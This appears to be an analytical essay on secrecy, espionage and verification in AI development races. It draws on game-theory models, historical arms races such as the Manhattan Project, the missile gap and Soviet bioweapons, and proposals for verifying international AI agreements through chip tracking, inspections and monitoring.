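A developer can gain a rival's capability without building it, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Delaney and colleagues cite an Anthropic post on detecting and preventing distillation attacks and a report that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. They give both as background to developers' reluctance to release models that could help competitors.

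Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so a deployment lag delays copying as well as rivals' knowledge of the model. Fear of copying may also lengthen the lag. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* predicted that companies would keep their largest models private, partly to prevent distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from them. Rivals would then see only the weaker models and might underestimate the companies' progress.

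The other way is to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are what someone needs to run it. Stealing them is worthwhile only if the model is better than those a thief can already download. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best public ones, so a thief would gain that much time, plus however long the developer had held the stolen model back. Theft is therefore more attractive when developers wait longer to release their models. But Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

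Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI in which teams play governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the game's three senior facilitators, who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and a side that was about to lose often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

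Theft may have helped close the gaps between teams, but the facilitators did not test this. Their findings are recollections, without a count of how often each event occurred. Players, who risk nothing, may also steal more readily than real governments or companies do. The games are therefore better evidence of what people expect in an AI race than of how much theft occurs.

### Learning a rival's strength and gaining it

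Espionage can reveal a rival's strength and can also make the spying competitor stronger, and these two effects change the race in different ways. The table shows the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' game with enmity 0.5. In the rows where one team spies or steals in secret, the other suspects nothing and so still follows the private-information rule.

| What the teams know and have | 0.9 against 0.7 | 0.9 against 0.3 |
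|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own capability | 40% | 40% |
| The leader secretly learns the laggard's capability | 33% | 20% |
| The laggard secretly learns the leader's capability | 60% | 40% |
| The laggard secretly learns it and steals enough to reach 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| Both know both capabilities | 60% | 0% |
| The laggard steals enough to reach 0.8, and both know it | 80% | 80% |

A leader that learns how strong its rival is can add precautions until it only just wins. In the first race, an unsuspecting laggard with a capability of 0.7 keeps a safety level of about 0.47, which gives it a performance of 0.23. The leader can then raise its own safety from 0.6 to almost 0.67. If the laggard instead spies on an unsuspecting leader, it sees a performance of 0.3 and wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. If the laggard is too far behind to overtake, the information makes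 no difference.

When µ = 1, one-sided spying lowers the average risk across all pairs of capabilities from 56 to 44 percent if the stronger team spies, and raises it to 59 percent if the weaker team does. If either team is equally likely to be the spy, the average is 52 percent, so in this game spying reduces the risk slightly overall.

Stealing capability is more dangerous, especially if the leader finds out. A leader that knew it was far ahead could take every precaution, but it would cut its safety to 0.2 if it discovered that its rival had reached 0.8. If the theft stays secret, the leader changes nothing and the risk is 50 percent. A thief that already knew it was close becomes a little more careful after the theft, because it can overtake the leader with fewer cuts to safety.

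In Stafford and colleagues' model, theft can make a reckless laggard more careful by letting it catch up. Theft could also undermine Stafford and Trager's bargain, because a laggard two discoveries behind could steal one and then prefer racing to accepting the leader's terms.

When rivals can restrain each other over time, spying and theft can both help. A spy who reports on a competitor's internal models shortens the deployment lag, and so the time in which the competitor can cheat unnoticed. Theft removes the advantage gained by cheating. In the pacing example with a hazard of 0.9, restraint lasts only if the deployment lag is at most 0.61. If the betrayed firm could steal the cheater's best internal model as soon as it noticed the cheating, the limit would rise to about 1.06. This benefit depends on the firm stealing only in response to cheating, because a firm that could steal at any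 time might use the model to get ahead.

### Private or public?

The underlying strength of AI developers is close to public information, because money, computing power and the number of researchers are hard to hide, at least roughly. Their position in the race becomes public after some months, so rivals know about large gaps but have to guess about small ones. Conduct and safety practices are closer to private information, because rivals can't check what a company announces about them. Facilitators of the game *Intelligence Rising* noticed that players representing companies tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it lower priority internally.

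Developers may also be unsure of their own strength. Redwood Research mentions people inside AI companies who were surprised by what their models could do or by how the public received them, and writes that ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone. This uncertainty puts developers a little closer to the no-information case, the safest in the static models. But a developer can test a model before release, so the uncertainty probably ends before the final decisions about safety.

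AI developers' current knowledge of each other's positions resembles what they would have under the neutral body that reveals capabilities only in lopsided races. They can tell when a rival is far behind, and when they can't tell who is ahead, they can infer that the race is close. In the example with µ = 1 and enmity 0.5, full disclosure was only slightly more dangerous than disclosure in lopsided races alone, so publishing exact positions might not change the danger much, though the result could differ for other values.

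Developers' limited knowledge of each other's conduct is the more serious gap, because if they wanted to slow down together, they would have to take most reports of each other's restraint on trust.

Researchers could test this picture with better data. If developers published, even a year late, when they finished training each model and first used it internally, researchers could measure deployment lags directly. Comparing developers' past estimates of their rivals' positions with what those rivals had at the time would show how much companies know about each other. Records of safety testing before and after the Mythos leak would be even more useful, because they could show whether competitors cut their tests when they learned that Anthropic was ahead.

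## Secrecy and disclosure in past technology races

Governments have hidden, displayed and exaggerated their progress in several past races, and declassified documents now show what each side believed at the time and how wrong it was. These cases are the closest thing to a historical test of the race models, but the danger in most of them was a buildup of weapons, while the models describe an accident that harms everyone.

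### The race against a German bomb

Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published it almost immediately. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept his 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret, now asked others for similar secrecy. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish on the subject, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two articles in the spring of 1939. On 29 April, a week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project. Szilard had more success in 1940, when Louis Turner agreed to delay an article on what turned out to be the plutonium route to a bomb.

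Scientists in the United States and Britain thought Germany was probably ahead in developing an atomic bomb. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were expected. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and had started earlier.

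The German physicists also believed they were ahead. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English manor, and secretly recorded their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics*, by Bernstein and Cassidy, quotes what they said on 6 August 1945, when they heard about Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's most influential scientist, first suggested that some American amateur had fooled his own government. Later that evening he admitted that he had never worked out how much uranium a bomb would need. His rough calculation came to about a ton, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms.

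In June 1942, the month of Compton's warning, Germany decided against a large bomb programme. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that German physicists had convinced themselves that a bomb was not feasible during the war, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties. Historians still dispute whether the project aimed to build a bomb at all (Kant 2002, *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*).

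Three months later, the United States gave its own programme top priority, partly out of fear of Germany and partly because of growing confidence that a bomb would work. It spent about $1.8 billion on the programme over the next three years, up from $15 million over the previous three.

### Safety under wartime secrecy

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would burn the whole world. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of this. In race-model terms, his enmity was below 1 even towards Nazi Germany.

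Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing Ord, write that American scientists went ahead with the atomic bomb without checking necessary calculations. But Ord reports that the team did the calculations immediately and concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible. He objects that secrecy prevented outside review, and that the scientists had a strong motive to find the bomb safe. In 1954, their successors at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, got a comparable calculation wrong. They expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because an ingredient they thought inert took part in the reaction.

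### Learning that Germany had no bomb

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American programme), would not rely on this conclusion, because failing to find a German bomb project did not prove that there wasn't one.

In November 1944, an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos captured German papers in Strasbourg. The US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, as writing that the papers proved Germany had no atomic weapons. The first American test came eight months later.

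In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes leaving the Manhattan Project before Christmas 1944 because he had joined only to deter a German bomb. Few others at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, according to the CERN Courier. The discovery that Germany was far behind did not slow the Americans down, because the project's leaders now had Japan in mind and some officials also wanted to impress the Soviet Union.

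*Are you really in a race?*, a forum essay, calls the Manhattan Project a mistake that may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew, though he adds that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. Both judgements can be right, since a reasonable decision can rest on a false belief. The decade estimate is much more speculative because it depends on what governments would have spent on a bomb in peacetime.

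### What secrecy gave away

Secrecy about the American atomic bomb programme gave Soviet scientists clues about it. In 1940, they inferred that the United States was working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. In August 1945, the United States published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, to mark which facts scientists could discuss. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down, but the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

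Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb was feasible. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on something that might prove impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, when spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima. A public demonstration can therefore speed up a rival even if it reveals nothing about the method.

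Soviet spies also provided information on how to build an atomic bomb. In September 1941, John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb, at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. By 1944, Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, was reviewing a batch of about 3,000 pages of documents.

The higher estimate of the time that spying saved, two years instead of one, rests mainly on plutonium. Soviet scientists learned about it from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about it from the American disclosures of August 1945, assuming they did not think of it themselves in those 29 months. In 1940 an American journal had published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, but Soviet scientists noticed the article only after the spies' reports.

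The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years earlier than American national security experts had expected, according to a dissertation by Houghton. American intelligence had first overestimated Germany's progress and then underestimated the Soviet Union's. Ord's dates suggest that the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States on the fission bomb and one to three years behind on the hydrogen bomb, depending on which Soviet test counts as the first.

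Ord expects spying to remain effective, though he concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including many foreign communists willing to help. He concludes that if key ideas in AI leak within about two months to two years, a developer that builds a powerful system first cannot count on its lead to give it time for safety work.

### The missile gap

In October 1957, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He meant intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. As Emery-Xu and colleagues explain, he hoped to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete and should give way on foreign policy.

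Many American officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead. *Are you really in a race?* quotes the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who said that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. If they were right, a surprise attack could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies drastically cut their estimate of the Soviet long-range ballistic missile force. The new estimate appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), with most details of the evidence blacked out. An essay in a CIA (1975) publication attributes the change to spies, intercepted communications and photographs, some of them from the first spy satellites. A later estimate, also published by the State Department,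 shows how the Soviet force then grew.

| American estimate | Period it covers | Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 1959 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Made in September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
| Made in September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 |
| Later estimate | Mid-1964 | 205–235 |

Ellsberg put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles in 1961 at four, against about 40 American ones. The essay dates this count to June 1961, but the official US estimate was not sharply cut until September, and even then its range was above four. By either figure, the United States was ahead.

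The September estimate also explains why the Soviet force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders chose to build a few and develop a better one. Meanwhile they deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. A working group had found only one operational ICBM site by April 1960, but the official figures remained high for more than a year, and the Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, kept the highest estimate.

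### What the truth did to the arms race

Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American missile buildup on the false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead, and suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly disclosing its capabilities. The dates only partly support this. The United States had about 40 ICBMs when it learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Governments plan such forces years in advance, so some of the later missiles may have been a response to the supposed Soviet lead, but the new information did not stop the buildup.

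Disclosure would also have exposed Soviet weakness. On 21 October 1961, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric signalled in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and *Are you really in a race?* argues that Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. It links the speech to the test of the largest bomb ever exploded, on 30 October, and more tentatively to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The test came only nine days after the speech, too soon for the speech to have been the reason for building the bomb.

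The growth of the Soviet missile force after 1961 is also weak evidence that exposure caused a buildup. The September estimate already predicted growth once the new missile was ready, because American analysts thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. In March 1963, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) judged that the Soviets were not trying to match American numbers but were unwilling to accept inferiority. If that was right, openness could have reassured the Americans while giving the Soviets more reason to catch up.

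### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Anyone with a radio receiver could verify the launch, unlike Khrushchev's missile claims. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it surprised American policymakers, who had underestimated Soviet progress. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to the delayed American satellite project. After a failed launch in December, the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958.

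*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article from the CIA's journal, suggests that Sputnik mostly surprised the public. Eisenhower had received intelligence about Soviet plans for several years, while ordinary Americans knew little. The launch may therefore have changed what voters and Congress demanded more than what the president knew. Race models treat each state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out the possibility that leaders who have known about a rival's capability for years will speed up when their public sees it.

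The most visible cost of the space race was money, with the United States spending more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others, and cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of its risks. That accident happened in 1986, 17 years after the Moon landing, so it is weak evidence about haste during the race.

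### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. They call the first one thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission bombs. Its government feared isolation or retaliation if others found out, since neither superpower wanted it to have the bomb.

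South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme only partly secret. When it refused international inspections, the United States grew suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but did not know how far the programme had got. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons in 1993, after they had been dismantled. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit secrecy with preventing a race. However, South Africa's neighbours had no comparable programmes to speed up, so there might have been no race even if South Africa's programme had been public.

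### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972, both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders believed the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat. They then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly in closed cities left off most maps.

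In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the city. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the accident killed more than 100 people, though they misdate it to 1982. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's leaders acknowledged the military's role only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the admission could no longer affect the race.

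Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists put speed before safety because they feared the United States would catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the view that they believed the Americans were already ahead. But whether they thought they were ahead or behind, they were hurrying because of a competitor that had left the race.

### When a rival held back

In three of these cases, one side restrained itself, so they can be compared with Fudenberg and Koh's models. The time before the other side learned of the restraint corresponds to the detection lag in the models.

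| Who held back | When | When the rival learned | What the rival did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, by deciding against a large bomb programme | June 1942 | November 1944 | The United States completed the bomb |
| The Soviet Union, by building few early ICBMs | About 1958 | September 1961 | The United States expanded its ICBM force more than twentyfold |
| The United States, by ending its biological weapons programme | November 1969 | Nixon announced it at once | The Soviet Union disbelieved it and expanded its own programme |

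None of the rivals stopped when the news arrived. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops after its rival does because continuing is no longer worth the risk and because it believes the rival has stopped. In 1944, the Americans continued despite Germany's restraint because they were still at war with Japan. In 1961, they expected the Soviet pause to be temporary. A short detection lag is of little use if the rival cannot confirm the report. In the biological case, the news was immediate, but a government could have continued such work in secret, and Soviet leaders assumed the United States would.

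### Sorting the cases by gap and information

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with a table of four historical cases. They classify each case by whether the gap between the laggard and a capable leader was small or large and whether capabilities were private or public, and then rate the laggard's risk-taking. The first four columns below give their classification, and the last shows the main danger in each case.

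| Case | Gap | Information | Their rating of risk | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African nuclear programme | Small | Private | Low | Isolation, or the spread of nuclear weapons |
| ICBM race | Large | Private | High | An arms buildup and nuclear war |
| Space race | Small | Public | High | Wasted money and lost crews |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large | Public | Low | The spread of nuclear weapons |

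The pattern matches the model's prediction that publicity makes a race more dangerous when rivals are close and less dangerous when they are far apart, but several of the placements are doubtful.

The gap between South Africa and its rivals was large by any obvious measure. South Africa had six nuclear bombs, while the superpowers had thousands. If its rivals were instead its neighbours, South Africa led by a wide margin.

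The ICBM case is in the large-gap row because the Americans believed they were far behind, although they were actually ahead. The case does not fit the model's private-information condition either, because the Americans had a specific but false belief about their rival. If they had treated the estimates as fact, the model would predict that they would compete less, as it does for any large public gap. Their behaviour better fits the model of Stafford and colleagues, in which a hostile laggard gambles when it can still catch up.

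The missile race was also largely about how many missiles each side had. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested an ICBM by the end of 1958, and most of what followed was production. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that races to accumulate existing weapons need a different model from theirs.

The missile race and the space race are also hard to treat as separate cases. They involved the same two countries at the same time, and a version of the first Soviet ICBM launched Sputnik. Yet the table lists the missile race as a large private gap and the space race as a small public one.

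Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and do not try to build any. Knowing this may contribute to their restraint, but they also accept inspections, receive civilian technology and face punishment if they cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Argentina and Brazil were technically able to build weapons, so the gap was smaller for some states than for others.

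The Soviet biological weapons programme is missing from the table, although it would fit the private, large-gap cell better than the ICBM race does. Soviet leaders believed they were behind, hid their work and took risks that led to a fatal accident.

### How much a handful of cases can prove

If high and low risk were equally likely in every cell, all four cases would match the model by chance one time in 16. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate a model they already had. With only one case in each cell, the effects of information also can't be separated from those of enmity, the size of the prize and the threat of war.

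The historical record is also selective. Outsiders usually hear about a secret programme because it succeeded, leaked or caused an accident. A government that learned of a rival's restraint and quietly cancelled its own project would leave little trace, so the known cases probably understate how often one side's restraint leads to the other's. *Are you really in a race?* collects examples of imaginary gaps, including the mid-1950s "bomber gap", when American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers but the Soviet Union had about 30. It acknowledges that intelligence has sometimes been right and has sometimes underestimated a rival, as with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

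Single cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims than for establishing general patterns. The missile gap is a counterexample to the claim that uncertainty about a rival always calms a race, and Sputnik is a counterexample to the claim that proof of a rival's abilities always does. To find out whether such information more often calms or intensifies races, historians would need a list of weapons programmes compiled without regard to how each one ended. For each programme, they could compare a government's spending and safety rules before and after its estimate of its rival changed.

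## Checking claims without giving away secrets

When the United States announced in 1969 that it was giving up its biological weapons, Soviet leaders did not believe it. Inspectors with free access to American laboratories might have convinced them, but the inspectors would also have seen the laboratories' other work. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspections can reveal other secrets in this way.

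### The price of being inspected

An arms race costs both sides money that an agreement could save. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, is not enough to explain it, because a state can always let its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would notice cheating immediately and would not need to trust anyone. But inspectors who search a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

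An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. For transparency, inspections must catch cheating often enough that it isn't worthwhile. For security, they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10. A conflict today would leave the inspecting state with 5 and the other with 3, and destroy the rest. The other state can try to build a weapon in secret, which costs 0.2 per period and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Once armed, it could demand 8. If future payoffs lose 10 percent of their value per period, Coe and Vaynman's conditions imply that the other state will keep an agreement only if the inspecting state has at least a 48 percent chance per period of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

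If the rival's spies and satellites would detect only 20 percent of attempts, the rival also needs inspections. In the table, each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the inspecting state.

| Value moved per 10 points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that both sides can accept | Is an agreement possible? |
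|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 56% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 70% | 56% | No |

The rate needed to deter cheating rises down the table because a state weakened by inspections has more to gain from arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections reveal nothing of military value besides whether a state is arming, some level of inspection always makes an agreement possible, however tempting cheating is.

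### Battleships and missile factories

States can avoid the trade-off between checking and secrecy by limiting only what they can see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers and checking would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections because it feared they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, and that France would then stop believing British promises of protection.

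The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of land-based missiles, shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between checking claims and protecting secrets. The missiles' mobile launchers could evade satellites, so both sides needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and place. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would study their other missiles. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet spies.

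In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that it could not hide enough to matter. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals had been resisting inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence.

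Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in all three settings they study, whose arms races account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That percentage measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Because Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, the cases are better evidence that the problem is real and serious than of how common it is.

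### What inspectors could check in AI

In AI, the equivalent of the missile sensor would be a check that shows a rival only whether a developer is following a rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors need to confirm that a developer produced its models in the way it says and that the models pass the agreed tests. To rule out undeclared computing, they must account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

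The table compares the main methods. The times are estimates based on how each method works, not results from trials.

| What inspectors check | Method | What it could reveal | When a violation would show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power use, permits | Location and size | During construction | In use for large sites |
| Where chips are | Timed signals from trusted servers | Location | At the next signal | New, but possible with existing technology |
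| Equipment on site | Inspections | Buildings, hardware and working practices | At the next visit | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
| Training runs | Monitoring devices in or around chips | Models, data and code, unless processed confidentially | During the run or soon after | Needs research and testing |
| Finished models | Agreed tests | Test results, and possibly the model | Before release, if the developer declares the model | Partly ready |
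| All of the above | Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know | Unpredictable | Nearly ready |

For firms like those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a method of checking is fast enough if it reveals, within the critical detection lag, that a rival has stopped. Regular visits might be that fast, but a search for hidden sites might not be.

### Data centres and chips

Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller sites. In three months, 10,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed could do about as much computation as OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4. That is far behind the 2026 frontier, but developers need less computation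 each year to reach a given capability.

Ownership records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Just 200,000 of these would be enough to fill 20 secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

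New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations come to require less computing power, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

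*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without a visit. Trusted servers in known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves the chip is within about 300 kilometres. The paper rates this method as not invasive and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively invasive.

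### Training runs

The work inside a data centre is more like the interwar aircraft industry, because a forbidden training run and a permitted one use the same chips and buildings. Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways to tell them apart. Security features in the chips could record what the chips do, network devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use.

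Sensors would let inspectors compare a cluster's computing capacity with the work its owner declares. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days of computing in a month. If the declared work explains only 270,000, the remaining 30,000 could come from 1,000 chips running secretly all month. Some of that gap may come from idle or broken chips, though, so a cheater could hide secret work within the margin of error. To check that a declared training run is real, inspectors could repeat part of it on their own computers.

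These devices can also expose more than an inspector would see by walking through the building. The data passing between chips can include the model itself, which a rival could steal. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices and analyse the data confidentially, so that inspectors learn only whether the declared work matches the record.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but most of these answers have not been put into practice. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If whistleblowers, interviews and foreign intelligence each had an independent 30 percent chance of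 exposing a violation, together they would have a 66 percent chance. But all three could fail together in a state that can intimidate its staff.

### Finished models

A rule could require developers to test whether a new model makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with the risk before releasing the model widely. Outside evaluators who already work inside companies could run these tests. A rival has more difficulty checking the result, because it must also know that the developer tested the model it later released, not a weaker one. To confirm this, inspectors need the same records of training and use that they need to check training runs.

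Rivals would also learn something about the developer's capability from a detailed test score. They would learn much less from a "pass" or "fail" result, and running the test inside a secure cluster would keep the model under the developer's control. But a developer can pass every test by declaring only some of its models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an audit framework whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers say this level is not yet feasible. Ordinary site visits are possible now, but they leave the time between visits unchecked.

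### How much detection is enough

Gan's model of a pause between two countries gives a rough idea of how often inspectors would have to catch cheating in time. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to a country, a secret advance that the other country doesn't answer is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other country catches the cheater in time, it restarts development and both return to an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

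That is a modest requirement, especially at the start of the pause, when the leader has 12 months to respond. An inspection system that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation would be good enough. After two years, the leader has less than six months to respond, and the system would have to find violations in 15 months on average. In Gan's example, that much monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 1.8, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

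Inspectors therefore can't rely on a fixed deadline for finding violations. Finding one after ten months would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later it would be too late, because the follower would need only 8.61 months to overtake the leader. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the countries can sustain the pause for only 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

Close rivals need better monitoring. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such rivals would never agree to a pause at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, but they could at least begin one if monitoring cost half as much.

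Deterring a violation is also easier than making sure it fails. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10 percent, inspectors would have to find violations in about five months on average at the start of the pause. The countries would accept that much monitoring only if it cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

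His figures leave out false alarms and the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman include the secrets but treat the cost of monitoring as negligible. An AI agreement would have to account for both the cost and the secrets, because monitoring technology could be expensive and inspectors would be close to valuable models.

### Intelligence instead of inspection

Foreign spies and satellites may still watch a state that refuses inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that relies on such surveillance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

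The threat depends on rivals knowing that a project exists, roughly how close it is to success, and which buildings or networks it relies on. After an attack, they also have to find out whether it worked.

One objection is that the most important progress happens out of sight. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model, serving customers or testing a better algorithm. One reply is that large projects involve many people and tend to leak, as Anthropic's Mythos did. But that leak gave rivals no results they could check, so intelligence may reveal a project without showing when it has become dangerous.

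Another reply is that the threat of sabotage works even if detection is unreliable, because sabotage is a heavy punishment. In Gan's example, if sabotage would leave the cheater with 0 instead of the 1 it would get from a race, a 22 percent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it, instead of 32 percent.

But a heavy punishment also does more harm when it is imposed by mistake. If faulty intelligence led to sabotage against an honest country 20 percent of the time, a country would gain less from being honest, and the chance of catching a cheater would have to rise from 22 to 38 percent to deter cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI, which would reduce such errors, but a rival would often have to see inside a data centre to tell them apart.

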